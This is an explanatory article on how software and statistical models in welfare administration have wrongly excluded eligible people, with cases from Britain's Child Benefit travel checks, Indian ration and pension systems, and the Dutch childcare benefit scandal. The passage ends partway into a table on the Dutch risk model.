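# Algorithmic decision support for frontline welfare officials and the record of wrongful exclusion

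## How do algorithms enter a benefits decision, and what is wrongful exclusion?

Algorithmic decision support in welfare is the use of software to help officials decide who receives public money or care, how much, and for how long. The software ranges from simple programs that compare two databases to statistical models and, more recently, language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. It usually supports frontline officials, meaning the caseworkers, assessors, clerks and inspectors who handle individual claims and have some say in the outcome. Governments mostly adopt it to save money, reduce paperwork and find fraud. Its best-known failures have hurt people who had done nothing wrong. In India, families lost food rations after failed identity checks. The Dutch tax authority ordered parents to repay childcare benefit they were entitled to, and the Australian government raised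 debts against people based on averaged income figures.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a parent in Britain claims Child Benefit, a weekly payment that goes to about 6.9 million families. The rules are simple for a welfare benefit. Broadly, the claimant must live in the United Kingdom and be responsible for a child under 16, or for a teenager still in full-time education below university level. Even so, processing the claim involves several people and databases. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, describes the process in some detail.

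The parent first fills in an application. At this stage, some agencies use a text assistant, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the rules, or an identity check, in which software compares a document, face or fingerprint with a stored record. An official may type in the answers or ask for missing ones, and a wrong date entered here can show up as a discrepancy years later. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax agency that runs Child Benefit, then uses data on births, residency and immigration status to check the evidence before it pays anything. This is data matching, which means comparing records about a person across databases to find discrepancies.

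The next step is the eligibility decision. Software can do the whole calculation where the law consists of fixed conditions and amounts. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight of benefits technology, treats such rule-based systems as AI, along with far more complex ones, because both fail in similar ways. A mistake in coding a rule can harm many people, who then have trouble finding its cause or contesting the result.

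After Child Benefit payments begin, HMRC may hear nothing more from the family until the child turns 16, so it depends on parents to report that they have moved abroad or that a child has left the household. Agencies run later checks to find people who have not reported such changes. They can choose whom to check by running another data match or by using a risk score, a number from a statistical model that ranks cases by their estimated chance of error, fraud or harm. Either method can produce a flag, an output that marks a person or claim as ineligible, suspicious or in need of checking.

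HMRC's new flag came from travel records. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office, the interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned those whom airline data showed as out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC knew the data could not prove where anyone lived, because a passenger who cancels a trip can still appear in it. Experienced staff therefore checked each person in the payroll tax system and dropped the case if they found continuing employment in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. For the rest, HMRC immediately suspended payment and wrote to ask for proof of residence. Claimants who sent good evidence kept the benefit, while those who did not reply lost it but could ask for reconsideration or appeal.

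In August 2025 HMRC began a much larger rollout and moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff it had planned to use were unavailable, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The Home Office search also covered five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, including some into people who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic and over the land border, so the data suggested they had never returned. The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases as ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out at the payroll check, compared with 54% and 46% in the pilot.

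The comparison is rough. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It accepts that its oversight was weak, and its chief executive, Marks (2026), welcomed the watchdog's report in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. Whatever explains the difference, the new order of work led HMRC to suspend payments to some parents whose payments would have continued under the earlier check.

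Much depends on when an official sees a case and what they can do at that point. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban distinguish between an official who keeps or changes a finished output, one who uses the output as a tool to reach a decision, and one who only supplies information and leaves the decision to the software. An official can also hear the appeal. All of these roles count as human involvement, but an official who hears appeals helps only the people who reach that stage.

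### Caseworkers, designers and discretion

The staff who ran the payroll check were exercising discretion, an official's legal and practical freedom to choose between outcomes in a case. Payroll records alone do not prove residence, so someone has to weigh a gap in pay, an occupational pension or an employer with offices abroad. The standard account of such work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers.

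Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of frontline officials, taken together, become the policy that citizens experience. Legislatures and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but frontline officials have too many cases to treat each person individually, so they develop routines for getting through the work. Lipsky also recognised that the freedom that lets a worker respond to an unusual case leaves room for favouritism and stereotyping, and that it affects poor people most because they cannot buy the service elsewhere. Still, Lipsky thought society was not ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

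*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over decisions at the Dutch office that awarded student grants. Officials there once knew most of their applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer produced the decision without an official's approval. A person assessed the case only if the student lodged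 a formal objection.

Bovens and Zouridis call this second stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the third, the system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data, agencies exchange records automatically, and officials no longer handle routine cases. Discretion passes to system designers and the legal specialists who work with them, who have to define the vague terms in statutes before the software can run. The Dutch grant system included one such definition, concerning students' travel expenses, that the administrative court did not accept. A designer who misreads a rule can wrong every claimant to whom it applies, whereas a caseworker who makes the same mistake wrongs only their own clients.

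The two authors saw real gains in the change. Software prevents decisions like that of the head of the grants department, who once saw through the window that an applicant had come by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. But the authors worried that the system would be too rigid to consider facts that matter to a just decision but have no field on the form. They proposed hardship clauses, public access to the decision rules and parliamentary scrutiny of how designers translate law into code.

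Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found the process further advanced. In 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions. Officials made the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case involved another country and the databases held too little information. The software thus also determined which families' cases reached an official. Another agency then used each decision in its work on a means-tested supplement, so errors could spread to that agency. Errors were also awkward to correct, because staff could not delete a retracted decision from the system and could only add a note that it was inaccurate.

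It is less certain how much discretion has left the front line. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in highly automated agencies still interpreted and made choices, but out of sight. In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2023) used data on 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation reduced the discretion they felt they had. It also made them both more legalistic and more accommodating in enforcing the rules, but the loss of felt discretion explained neither effect. In *Digital discretion*, a review of 44 articles, Busch and Henriksen suggest that technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values in frontline work while weakening professional and relational ones. The original argument was also limited to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. It fits student grants better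 than, for example, assessments of how much help a disabled person needs at home.

### Two errors and one calculation

Wrongful exclusion, or exclusion error, means denying, stopping, cutting or reclaiming a benefit from someone legally entitled to it. A temporary stop counts, because a parent who gets the money back in November still went without it in October. Inclusion error is the opposite mistake, paying a benefit to someone not entitled to it. Development economists have long used this distinction. Cornia and Stewart (1993), in *Two errors of targeting*, analysed how the two errors are related, and most of the flaws they found in food programmes in nine countries were errors of one kind or the other.

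Agencies act on imperfect information, so reducing wrongful inclusion often increases wrongful exclusion, and vice versa. If an agency demands more documents, it keeps out some people with no valid claim, but also some who have one and cannot find the papers. If it lowers the threshold for flagging a case, it finds more ineligible people but also flags more eligible ones.

The arithmetic is easier to see in an example, whose numbers are all invented. An agency pays 100,000 recipients, of whom 2,000 are ineligible. Its tool flags 90% of the ineligible, or 1,800 people, and only 5% of the eligible. But there are 98,000 eligible recipients, and 5% of them comes to 4,900. The tool has flagged 6,700 people in all. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the flag is right:

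precision = 1,800 / (1,800 + 4,900) ≈ 27%

The other 73% of the people flagged are entitled to their benefit. A vendor could still truthfully say that the tool finds 90% of ineligible recipients and leaves 95% of eligible ones unflagged.

Precision is low here mainly because ineligible people are rare. If 10,000 of the recipients were ineligible, the same tool would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones, for a precision of 67%. Child Benefit is probably closer to the first case, since HMRC estimates that overpayments from fraud and error make up 2.0% of spending, though the share of claimants who are ineligible may differ.

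If the agency raises the flagging threshold so that the tool flags 60% of the original 2,000 ineligible recipients and 1% of the eligible ones, wrong flags fall from 4,900 to 980 and precision rises to 55%. But the number of ineligible people who keep receiving money rises from 200 to 800.

Nobody loses money because of a flag until the agency acts on it. If officials review all 6,700 of the original flags before any payment stops, and recognise every eligible person, the 4,900 eligible people keep their benefit. If officials clear only half of the eligible people, 2,450 lose it wrongly. If the agency suspends payments before reviewing the flags, as HMRC did, all 4,900 go without for a while. Extra information can also ease the trade-off at this stage. In HMRC's pilot, 54% of the matches investigated were ineligible, compared with 61% of the cases that remained after staff had made their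 early checks. The gain in precision was modest, but it meant that about one matched claimant in eight never had a payment suspended.

Calculation alone can't determine whether an agency should worry more about excluding eligible people or including ineligible ones. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* uses household survey data to compare two programmes, and one looks better if a government is more worried about exclusion, the other if it is more worried about inclusion. *Second-Best Fairness*, which reports large experiments in the United States and Norway, found that most people mind it more when someone gets less than they deserve than when someone gets more, with substantial differences between the two countries. It calls getting less than one deserves a "false negative", but fraud investigators would call an eligible person flagged by their tool a "false positive", so either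 term can refer to the same injustice.

### Why agencies undercount exclusion

Agencies generally know more about their inclusion errors than about their exclusion errors. They can estimate overpayments by investigating a sample of current recipients, but the people they have wrongly turned away are not in that sample. HMRC's headline figure for fraud and error in Child Benefit, £270 million in 2024-25, is an estimate of overpayments.

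Appeal figures do not fill the gap, because they include only people who received the letter, realised the decision was wrong, gathered the evidence and persisted, perhaps for weeks without the money. In the 2025 rollout, claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. A parent who was entitled to the benefit but gave up partway through would have lost it for not responding, just as a family that had emigrated would. If HMRC counted any such parents as ineligible, the travel match looks more precise than it was.

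According to Lipsky, people who know their rights may still give up because protesting risks antagonising the worker on whom the next decision depends. This risk is greatest for clients who are poor or who differ from most officials in race or language. Others give up before there is a decision to appeal. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that an unhelpful chatbot can waste so much of applicants' time that eligible people abandon their claims, which the agency may mistake for a fall in demand.

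Compensation is an even poorer measure. HMRC offered it to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. If the 59% estimate holds for all 23,794 enquiries, about 14,000 claimants were eligible or dropped out at the payroll check. When the National Audit Office asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. The auditors replied that HMRC's performance measures were built around compliance and gave limited evidence of that experience. HMRC could not tell them how long it had taken, on average, to restore a payment. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants affected by the rollout.

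## How did eligible people in India lose rations and pensions?

Agencies rarely count the people they exclude by mistake. In India, economists, journalists, a court and opposition legislators have pushed for some of this counting, which shows that people lost benefits in several ways. Jharkhand required families to provide a fingerprint to collect their grain. Telangana used software that wrongly listed poor families as car owners. Haryana stopped pensions because of a family database that listed living people as dead and a nine-year-old as a high earner.

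### The ration system and Aadhaar

Most of these cases involve food. India's public distribution system supplies free or heavily subsidised grain to about 800 million people through roughly 551,000 ration shops, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary committee's report. Licensed dealers run the shops. Each household has a ration card, and the standard entitlement is 5 kilograms of grain per person per month.

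Governments have long worried about leakage, which is grain that they send to the shops but cardholders never receive. The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues wrote in Ideas for India in 2020 that surveys had found leakage of 80–85% in Jharkhand in the early 2000s. By early 2017 it had fallen to around 20%, before most of the technology described here arrived. The two main ways for dealers to steal are to give customers less than their due while recording the full amount, and to record sales to people who received nothing. An identity check makes invented sales harder, but it can't stop a dealer from giving customers too little.

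The identity check relies on Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that a central authority issues to Indian residents and links to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. If a finger matches the stored print, the person at the counter is very probably the person who enrolled, but the match does not show that person's income. States that wanted to find ineligible cardholders therefore needed other data, and Telangana and Haryana built systems to combine it.

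### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

In Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, the new procedure required a household to link a member's Aadhaar number to its ration card. A member then had to place a finger on an electronic machine in the ration shop, which compared the print with the Aadhaar record, usually over the internet. The dealer could record a sale once the two matched. A family still entitled to grain could fail these checks because nobody had made the link, the connection was down, or age or manual labour had worn down someone's fingertips.

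*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) evaluated the change with a large randomised experiment. The government introduced the machines early in 87 of 132 sub-districts, chosen at random, and waited until May 2017 in the other 45. Because the choice was random, the machines are the most likely explanation for any later difference between the groups. The economists followed 3,840 beneficiaries and compared what they received with the grain the government had sent to the shops.

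Leakage did not fall, and the average value of the rations people received hardly changed, but the share of beneficiaries who received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points. Muralidharan and colleagues found the losses mainly among households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card before the experiment, whose benefits fell by about 10%. In the same survey data, these households tended to be poorer, less educated and lower-caste. Some people who still got their grain had to make extra trips to the shop, which could cost them a day's wages.

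The machines did so little to reduce leakage partly because there was little identity fraud to prevent. At most 3% of ration cards in the study area were fake. The machines also did not change dealers' incentives. The government kept delivering grain according to the number of cards attached to each shop, so a dealer who turned a family away kept that family's grain. Judging by digital records, the average dealer in the early areas held 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain by the end of June 2017, roughly a month's supply.

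In July 2017 the state tried to recover this grain through a policy called reconciliation. It cut each dealer's next delivery by the amount of grain recorded as left over, including leftovers from before the policy began. A dealer with a month's grain on the books would get no delivery the next month, even though many dealers had already disposed of theirs. Deliveries in the early areas fell short by about 38% on average, and some dealers told customers they had nothing to hand out.

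In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people received no rations. Over the policy's four months, cardholders bore 49% of the cut in deliveries through smaller or missing rations, and dealers absorbed the rest. After both groups complained, the government granted more and more exemptions and then suspended the policy. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that, across all the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

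Drèze and colleagues accept most of these findings. Their survey of 890 households in June 2017 had led them to describe fingerprint checks as "pain without gain", and they read the experiment as confirmation. They object to the claim that corruption fell. The fall came during reconciliation, which the state introduced everywhere at once, so it was measured against earlier trends rather than a randomised control group. It also faded within about three months. In their view, dealers had briefly given back grain they had kept earlier, and the state had not found a lasting way to stop them keeping grain.

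Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation in a published response. They argue that reconciliation depends on fingerprint checks, since the government cannot adjust deliveries without reliable records of sales. They attribute most of the harm to how the state managed the transition. If the state had written off every dealer's past leftovers and counted only new ones, they say, it might have reduced leakage without taking food from cardholders. Drèze and colleagues call this speculative and add that simpler smart cards could have produced the same records.

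The experiment gives good evidence that the fingerprint requirement, introduced by itself, excluded people without reducing leakage. It can't show whether better-managed reconciliation would have worked, and it didn't cover Jharkhand's second attempt at reconciliation in August 2018. But the estimate of how many people lost rations doesn't depend on who is right about corruption.

Dealers were best placed to notice a wrongful refusal because they often knew their customers. Drèze and colleagues imagine a widow whose fingerprints the machine cannot read. Before reconciliation, her dealer might have given her rice anyway, because he lost nothing by doing so. Afterwards, any grain he handed over without a recorded match would come out of his next delivery. The new accounting thus discouraged informal overrides (decisions to depart from the tool's output), and Jharkhand had no effective official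 override to replace them.

Andhra Pradesh, in the south, used biometric "Smartcards" to pay pensions and the wages of people on a rural employment scheme, with ample provision for manual override when a card or fingerprint check failed. In an earlier experiment there, the same three economists found less leakage and no loss of access. The override may not explain the whole contrast, because this programme paid cash while the other supplied grain through shopkeepers. Still, in a later review of both reforms, Muralidharan and colleagues put building in safeguards first among five policy suggestions.

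Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards outright. In March 2017 its most senior civil servant announced that cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The government later listed the removal of "fake" cards among its achievements, giving totals that ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The Wire reported that Muralidharan and colleagues checked 213 cancelled cards from their sample and found that only 26 were fake. If we treat a missing link as a flag for a fake card, its precision (the share of flagged cards that were fake) was about 12%.

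The other 88% belonged to real households, which The Wire took to mean that they qualified for rations. Drèze and colleagues concede that a few may have been ineligible, but most rural households in the state were eligible and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility. The government did not warn the families or tell them why it had cancelled their cards. One of the families was Santoshi Kumari's. She died in September 2017, aged 11, and neighbours and activists said that she had been asking for rice. The government blamed malaria, though the state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

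### Another man's car in Telangana

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares a three-room house in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her husband pulled a rickshaw until he fell ill with cancer. In 2021 the state of Telangana refused the family a food security card, its name for a ration card, because it wrongly believed he owned a car. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), based on a year-long investigation with Al Jazeera, traces the mistake to the Samagra Vedika system.

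Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed Samagra Vedika, which the Hyderabad police first used in 2016 to profile people of interest. Telangana tried it on food rations the same year and extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. Families qualify for subsidised food if their annual income is below 150,000 rupees in the countryside or 200,000 in towns, they own no four-wheeled vehicle or business, and no member has a regular job. The system searches up to 30 government databases, and if it matches an applicant to a record that would disqualify them, it tags them as ineligible.

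The search would be easy if every database used the same identifier. Vehicle records, property records and ration cards often have only a name, address and date of birth in common, and clerks spell Indian names in many ways. Requiring identical spelling would miss a large number of true matches. Telangana therefore uses entity resolution, software that decides whether records with differing names or addresses belong to the same person. Amnesty International, which published a technical study of the method, divides it into three stages:

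1. The software cleans the data, discards pairs of records that cannot match and groups those that look similar, because comparing every record with every other would take too long.
2. It measures how alike the records in each remaining pair are, and a machine-learning model estimates how likely they are to refer to one person.
3. It gathers the pairs it has accepted into clusters, each of which it treats as a single person.

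Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller, was called Syed Ali. Samagra Vedika treated him and a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali as one person, so it added the car to Syed Ali's profile. The eligibility rule then worked as its designers intended, disqualifying the family because the profile included a car.

This kind of mistake becomes more likely as the databases grow, because the software compares each applicant with more possible car owners and each comparison could produce a false match. A stricter standard for accepting matches would reduce that risk but miss more people who do own cars. Outsiders cannot tell how Telangana balanced these two errors. The state refused to release the source code, saying the company had rights over it, and Amnesty International abandoned its audit because it could not access the software.

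Officials still had to carry out physical checks and formally made the decision, but the rules required them to consult Samagra Vedika first. They could go against its output only if they supplied reasons and evidence. To approve Bee's application, an official would have had to show that her husband did not own a vehicle registered to somebody else, which was far more work than refusing her.

Bee did that work herself. With help from a local charity, she found the car's registration number and then its real owner. Officials agreed that the match was wrong, but then told her that her family's income was too high. The investigation found that it was not. Bee says nobody ever visited the house to check. She had lost her original card in 2016 and was still without one in January 2024.

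SQ Masood, an activist with the same charity, challenged the cancellations in court. His lawyer argued that the state had cancelled cards by computer without giving anyone a hearing. In April 2022 the Supreme Court said Telangana should have been more cautious. It ordered field verification of every card cancelled under a 2016 central government directive, after hearing that the state had applied 17 criteria. Deccan Herald put the number at 2.1 million cards, while the Pulitzer Center article gives 1.9 million.

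By July 2022, Telangana had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The Pulitzer Center article treats this percentage as the minimum rate of wrongful rejection, but the real rate could be higher or lower.

The rate among all cancelled cards could be higher than 7.5% because only about a quarter of the households that had lost cards applied. Some of the others may have moved away, given up or never heard of the exercise. The administration that had cancelled the cards also judged the applications, and Bee's experience suggests that it could admit one error and still refuse an eligible family. The rate could also be lower, because households that knew they qualified had more reason to apply than those that really did own a car, and some families may have qualified by 2022 only because they had become poorer since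 the cancellation.

If each approval corrected a wrongful cancellation, the state had wrongly cancelled the cards of at least 15,471 households. If the same rate held for all 1.9 million cards, the number would be about 143,000. Neither figure measures the accuracy of Samagra Vedika, because officials cancelled some cards for other reasons, including problems with Aadhaar entries. The state has said it attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and corrected most of those errors. The court-ordered figures are a reason to doubt that claim, but they cannot disprove it, because they count approvals rather than mismatched records.

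Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's information technology department, defended Samagra Vedika by saying that the in-person verification it replaced had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque, open to misuse and led to corruption. His concern is reasonable. Bee's husband could once buy rice at one rupee a kilogram when the market price was about 40, and an official who decides who gets that price can take bribes for it. But corruption under the old process is no reason to think that Samagra Vedika matched the right people, and the new process was opaque too. Masood says that local officials used to be able to explain a refusal and advise people what to do, but now they "just don't know".

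### Haryana's family database

Haryana, a northern state next to Delhi, went further than matching records about applicants by building a permanent database of families, the Parivar Pehchan Patra (family identity card). Enrolment was compulsory for anyone claiming welfare. Each family has an eight-digit number linked to information about its members' births, deaths, jobs, property and income. The head of the department in charge called the database a "single source of truth". From June 2020 the state used it to decide, among other things, who should receive the monthly old-age pension of 2,750 rupees, for which a couple's annual income must not exceed 300,000 rupees.

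In March 2022, 102-year-old Dhuli Chand stopped receiving his pension because the database listed him as dead. His family visited government offices at least ten times, five of them with Chand himself, but officials did not correct his record. They restored his pension only after he hired a band that September, dressed as a groom and rode to meet them in a mock wedding procession. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports his case and others that involved less publicity.

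One couple, Ram Chander and Ompati, got their status changed to "alive" in July 2022, but a second government database still listed them as dead. The district office told Chander that the error was gone, but the local data operator told him it was still there, and he went back and forth between them. Daya Kor, a widow, lost her pension because the records gave both her and her nine-year-old granddaughter an annual income of 600,000 rupees. Officials asked the family for an income certificate to correct this, but the family had to produce its entry in the database to get the certificate.

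Opposition members asked about the problem in the state assembly. According to the chief minister's reply, published as Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families*, Haryana had stopped 104,655 old-age, widow, disability and other pensions by 18 February 2023 because of information in the database. It had restored 67,614 of them, or 65%, after re-verification. The government emphasised that beneficiaries had supplied the information themselves.

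The 65% needs some care, because a single district, Yamunanagar, accounts for half of the restorations. The table separates it from the others.

| Pensions | Stopped | Restored | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All districts, 2021–22 and 2022–23 | 104,655 | 67,614 | 65% |
| Yamunanagar, both years | 37,988 | 34,347 | 90% |
| Other districts, both years | 66,667 | 33,267 | 50% |
| Other districts, 2021–22 only | 48,411 | 29,672 | 61% |
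| Other districts, 2022–23 only | 18,256 | 3,595 | 20% |

Almost all of Yamunanagar's cases date from 2022–23, when the district stopped 35,535 pensions and restored 32,741. That looks like one large mistake followed by a bulk correction, although the government gave no explanation. Even excluding Yamunanagar, half of the stopped pensions were restored, which is a very poor result for a system meant to identify ineligible people.

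The true share of wrongful stops was probably higher. Outside Yamunanagar, Haryana had restored 61% of the pensions it stopped in the earlier year but only 20% of those it stopped in the later one. The simpler explanation for the gap is that officials had had less time to review the later cases, and the reply says that re-verification was still under way. The later decisions may also have been more accurate. Some of the 37,041 people whose pensions remained stopped may therefore have been entitled to them. Most were elderly, and 5,862 had been receiving widows' pensions. In August 2023 the chief minister told the assembly that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 old-age pensions halted because of the database belonged to people later found eligible.

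A second Haryana Assembly reply under the same title gives a much smaller figure, 21,034 pensions withheld from May 2022 onwards. The government did not reconcile the two replies, but the first suggests an explanation. Subtracting the 32,741 pensions that Yamunanagar restored from all 53,791 stopped in 2022–23 leaves 21,050, only 16 more than the second reply's figure. The second reply therefore probably covers only that year and excludes the pensions Yamunanagar had already restored. If so, it leaves out more than 32,000 people who went without a pension for a time.

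The same reply reports a far larger loss of rations in December 2022, when Haryana withdrew yellow ration cards, which are for poor households, from 960,235 families. The state reissued cards to 130,068 of them (about 14%) after they asked for re-verification. As in Telangana, this percentage depends on who asked and how the state judged their cases.

It also describes how Haryana estimated income. Where it could, the state used records such as tax returns, government payrolls, industrial wages and payments to farmers for their crops. It also inferred income from a family's electricity consumption. In other cases, a committee of five local people assessed the family's income: a government employee as leader, a computer operator, a volunteer, a social worker and a student. Each member made an independent estimate, and the final figure was "based on logic-based artificial intelligence".

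That phrase could describe many methods, from picking the middle estimate to using a statistical model that gives some members more weight. The government did not answer Al Jazeera's questions about the formula. Combining independent estimates is sensible in principle because it limits the damage that one careless or vindictive neighbour can do. But it also means that no single member of the five decides the income figure, and a member who knows why a family is poor may be unable to explain why the figure is so high. Families can appeal to a higher committee with a similar membership.

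Errors continued after the scandal. In July 2025 Mahavir Singh, who was 73, learned that the database listed him as dead along with his wife, who had died the year before. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* quotes an official who attributed the problem to an Aadhaar card that nobody had updated in the family database and promised that the pension would resume after the update.

### The card suspensions of 2026

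By 2026, governments across India were routinely cancelling ration cards. PRS Legislative Research reports that they removed 68 million between 2013 and 2025, which the parliamentary committee counted as an improvement in targeting. They deleted 4.14 million in 2025 alone, including 1.34 million in Haryana, more than in any other state, according to The Pioneer's *41.41 lakh fake ration cards deleted in 2025* (a lakh is 100,000). The Jharkhand study found that a cancelled card may be neither "fake", the headline's term, nor "ineligible", the term used in the government figures.

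Delhi announced its own purge in May 2026. The Patriot's *Ration card income eligibility to be raised to Rs 2.5 lakh* (2026) reports that the city had cancelled about 772,000 "invalid" cards. That number probably refers to people, because only weeks earlier Rediff's *Delhi Scraps Thousands of Ration Cards, Eyes AI for Verification* (2026) reported about 1.55 million cards in circulation and just over 45,000 cancellations since January 2025. The reports also differ on the reasons. The Patriot reports 144,000 removals because of income, whereas The Pioneer's *Delhi started issuing new ration cards from May 15* (2026) reports 646,123 people above the income limit.

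At the same time, Delhi planned to raise that income limit from 120,000 to 250,000 rupees a year. Cancelling the card of someone who earned 200,000 rupees was not wrongful exclusion under the old limit, but that person could qualify under the new one. They would have to apply again, and Delhi had issued no new cards for 13 years.

The largest action began in October under a central government plan to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). A card counts as inactive if nobody has used it for six months. The Tribune's *Centre mandates e-KYC for ration cards every 5 years* quotes the order, which requires state governments to visit the households and complete an electronic identity check (e-KYC) within three months before deciding what to do. The households get no rations in the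 meantime.

Six months without a purchase is weak evidence that a family is ineligible. Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* says the policy targets people who obtained cards mainly to qualify for other schemes, such as public health insurance. But a family may have left for seasonal work, or the ration shop's machine may have rejected its fingerprints month after month. In the data, a family that the shop kept turning away can look the same as one that didn't want the grain. The e-KYC check normally relies on Aadhaar biometrics too, so people with worn fingerprints may fail again. In LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026), a research group that has documented such exclusions in four states, including Jharkhand and Telangana, still lists biometric failures and poor complaint procedures among the causes.

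The household visits are therefore the main safeguard. The 15.8 million cards average about 29 for each ration shop in the country. That may be feasible in three months, but some shops will have more, and some states were struggling early. By 23 October, Kerala had asked for more time to complete e-KYC (Hindustan Times, *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC*, 2026).

The central government also wants to automate more of the process. In May 2026 it presented a five-year plan for the ration system that includes an AI-driven registry of beneficiaries, updated in real time with data from other ministries. Press Information Bureau's *SARTHAK-PDS Scheme* (2026), the official summary, also describes a planned AI service that would take complaints in several languages by telephone and WhatsApp and could handle 300,000 interactions a day.

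No national count of suspended cards belonging to eligible families had appeared by early December 2026. The closest figure comes from an August report in the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026), apparently about part or all of Jharkhand. Officials there said they were removing 163,000 people, 26% of those the central government had identified, which implies that it had identified about 627,000. They said the list included people who had not collected rations for six months. Local officials may have found the other 74% eligible, or may not have checked them yet.

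## What did Dutch officials know when they reviewed childcare benefit claims?

The Dutch tax authority's risk model only chose which childcare benefit claims officials should check. Officials decided each of these claims themselves, whereas officials in India often had to overturn a tool's output before they could help someone. The Dutch officials could see the parent's file and ask for evidence, but nobody told them why the model had picked the claim. Between 2013 and 2019 these checks, together with separate fraud investigations, left many parents owing tens of thousands of euros, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. A parliamentary inquiry reported on the scandal in 2020 under the title *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned a month later.

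### A benefit paid in advance

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, and the parents pay the rest. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an investigation of the risk model, puts the state's share at up to 96% for low-income families and about a third for high-income ones.

The tax authority's benefits department paid childcare benefit in advance, usually before it could check the details. It worked out the final amount after the year ended and reclaimed any excess. Some repayments were therefore routine, for example when a parent earned more than expected.

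Until late 2019, the department could also reclaim a parent's entire benefit. If a parent had not paid a small part of their own share, or some information was missing, officials treated the whole claim as invalid. Suppose a single mother's childcare cost €6,000 in the first half of a year. The state advanced 96% of it, or €5,760, and she owed the childcare centre the other €240. If she paid only €200, the department could demand the full €5,760 back because she had left €40 unpaid. The poorest parents had the most to lose under this rule because the state had paid the largest share of their costs.

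### How the model ranked claims

The model ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019, just before the department paid out childcare and rent benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November, describes how the model worked. One stated purpose was to catch mistakes early so that parents would not build up large debts. The department also wanted to stop abuse, especially after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

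Staff trained the model on thousands of correct and incorrect claims, most of which officials had reviewed by hand. The software looked for statistical links between a claim's correctness and several dozen indicators, including income, benefit debts, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Analysts later added the results of new reviews, which covered both claims the model had selected and claims drawn at random.

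This method is weak because the "incorrect" claims were those that officials had judged incorrect when they applied the all-or-nothing rule. The training therefore fitted the model to officials' past decisions rather than to whether parents had a right to help. In one example from the ministry's letter, paying only a small share of the childcare costs often raised a parent's score because officials had found more errors among such parents. Those were also the parents with low incomes.

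One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received a higher score. The ministry explained that staff had found more mistakes in non-citizens' claims, and that the Bulgarian fraud had also influenced the choice of indicator. Being a non-citizen was not enough on its own to put a claim among the highest scores. Analysts dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped predict errors. A second indicator measured how long ago the applicant's citizen service number had become active, to show how long the person had been in the Netherlands.

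*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the government sent to parliament in April 2022, compares the childcare claimants whom officials reviewed after selection with all recipients.

| Childcare benefit claimants | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
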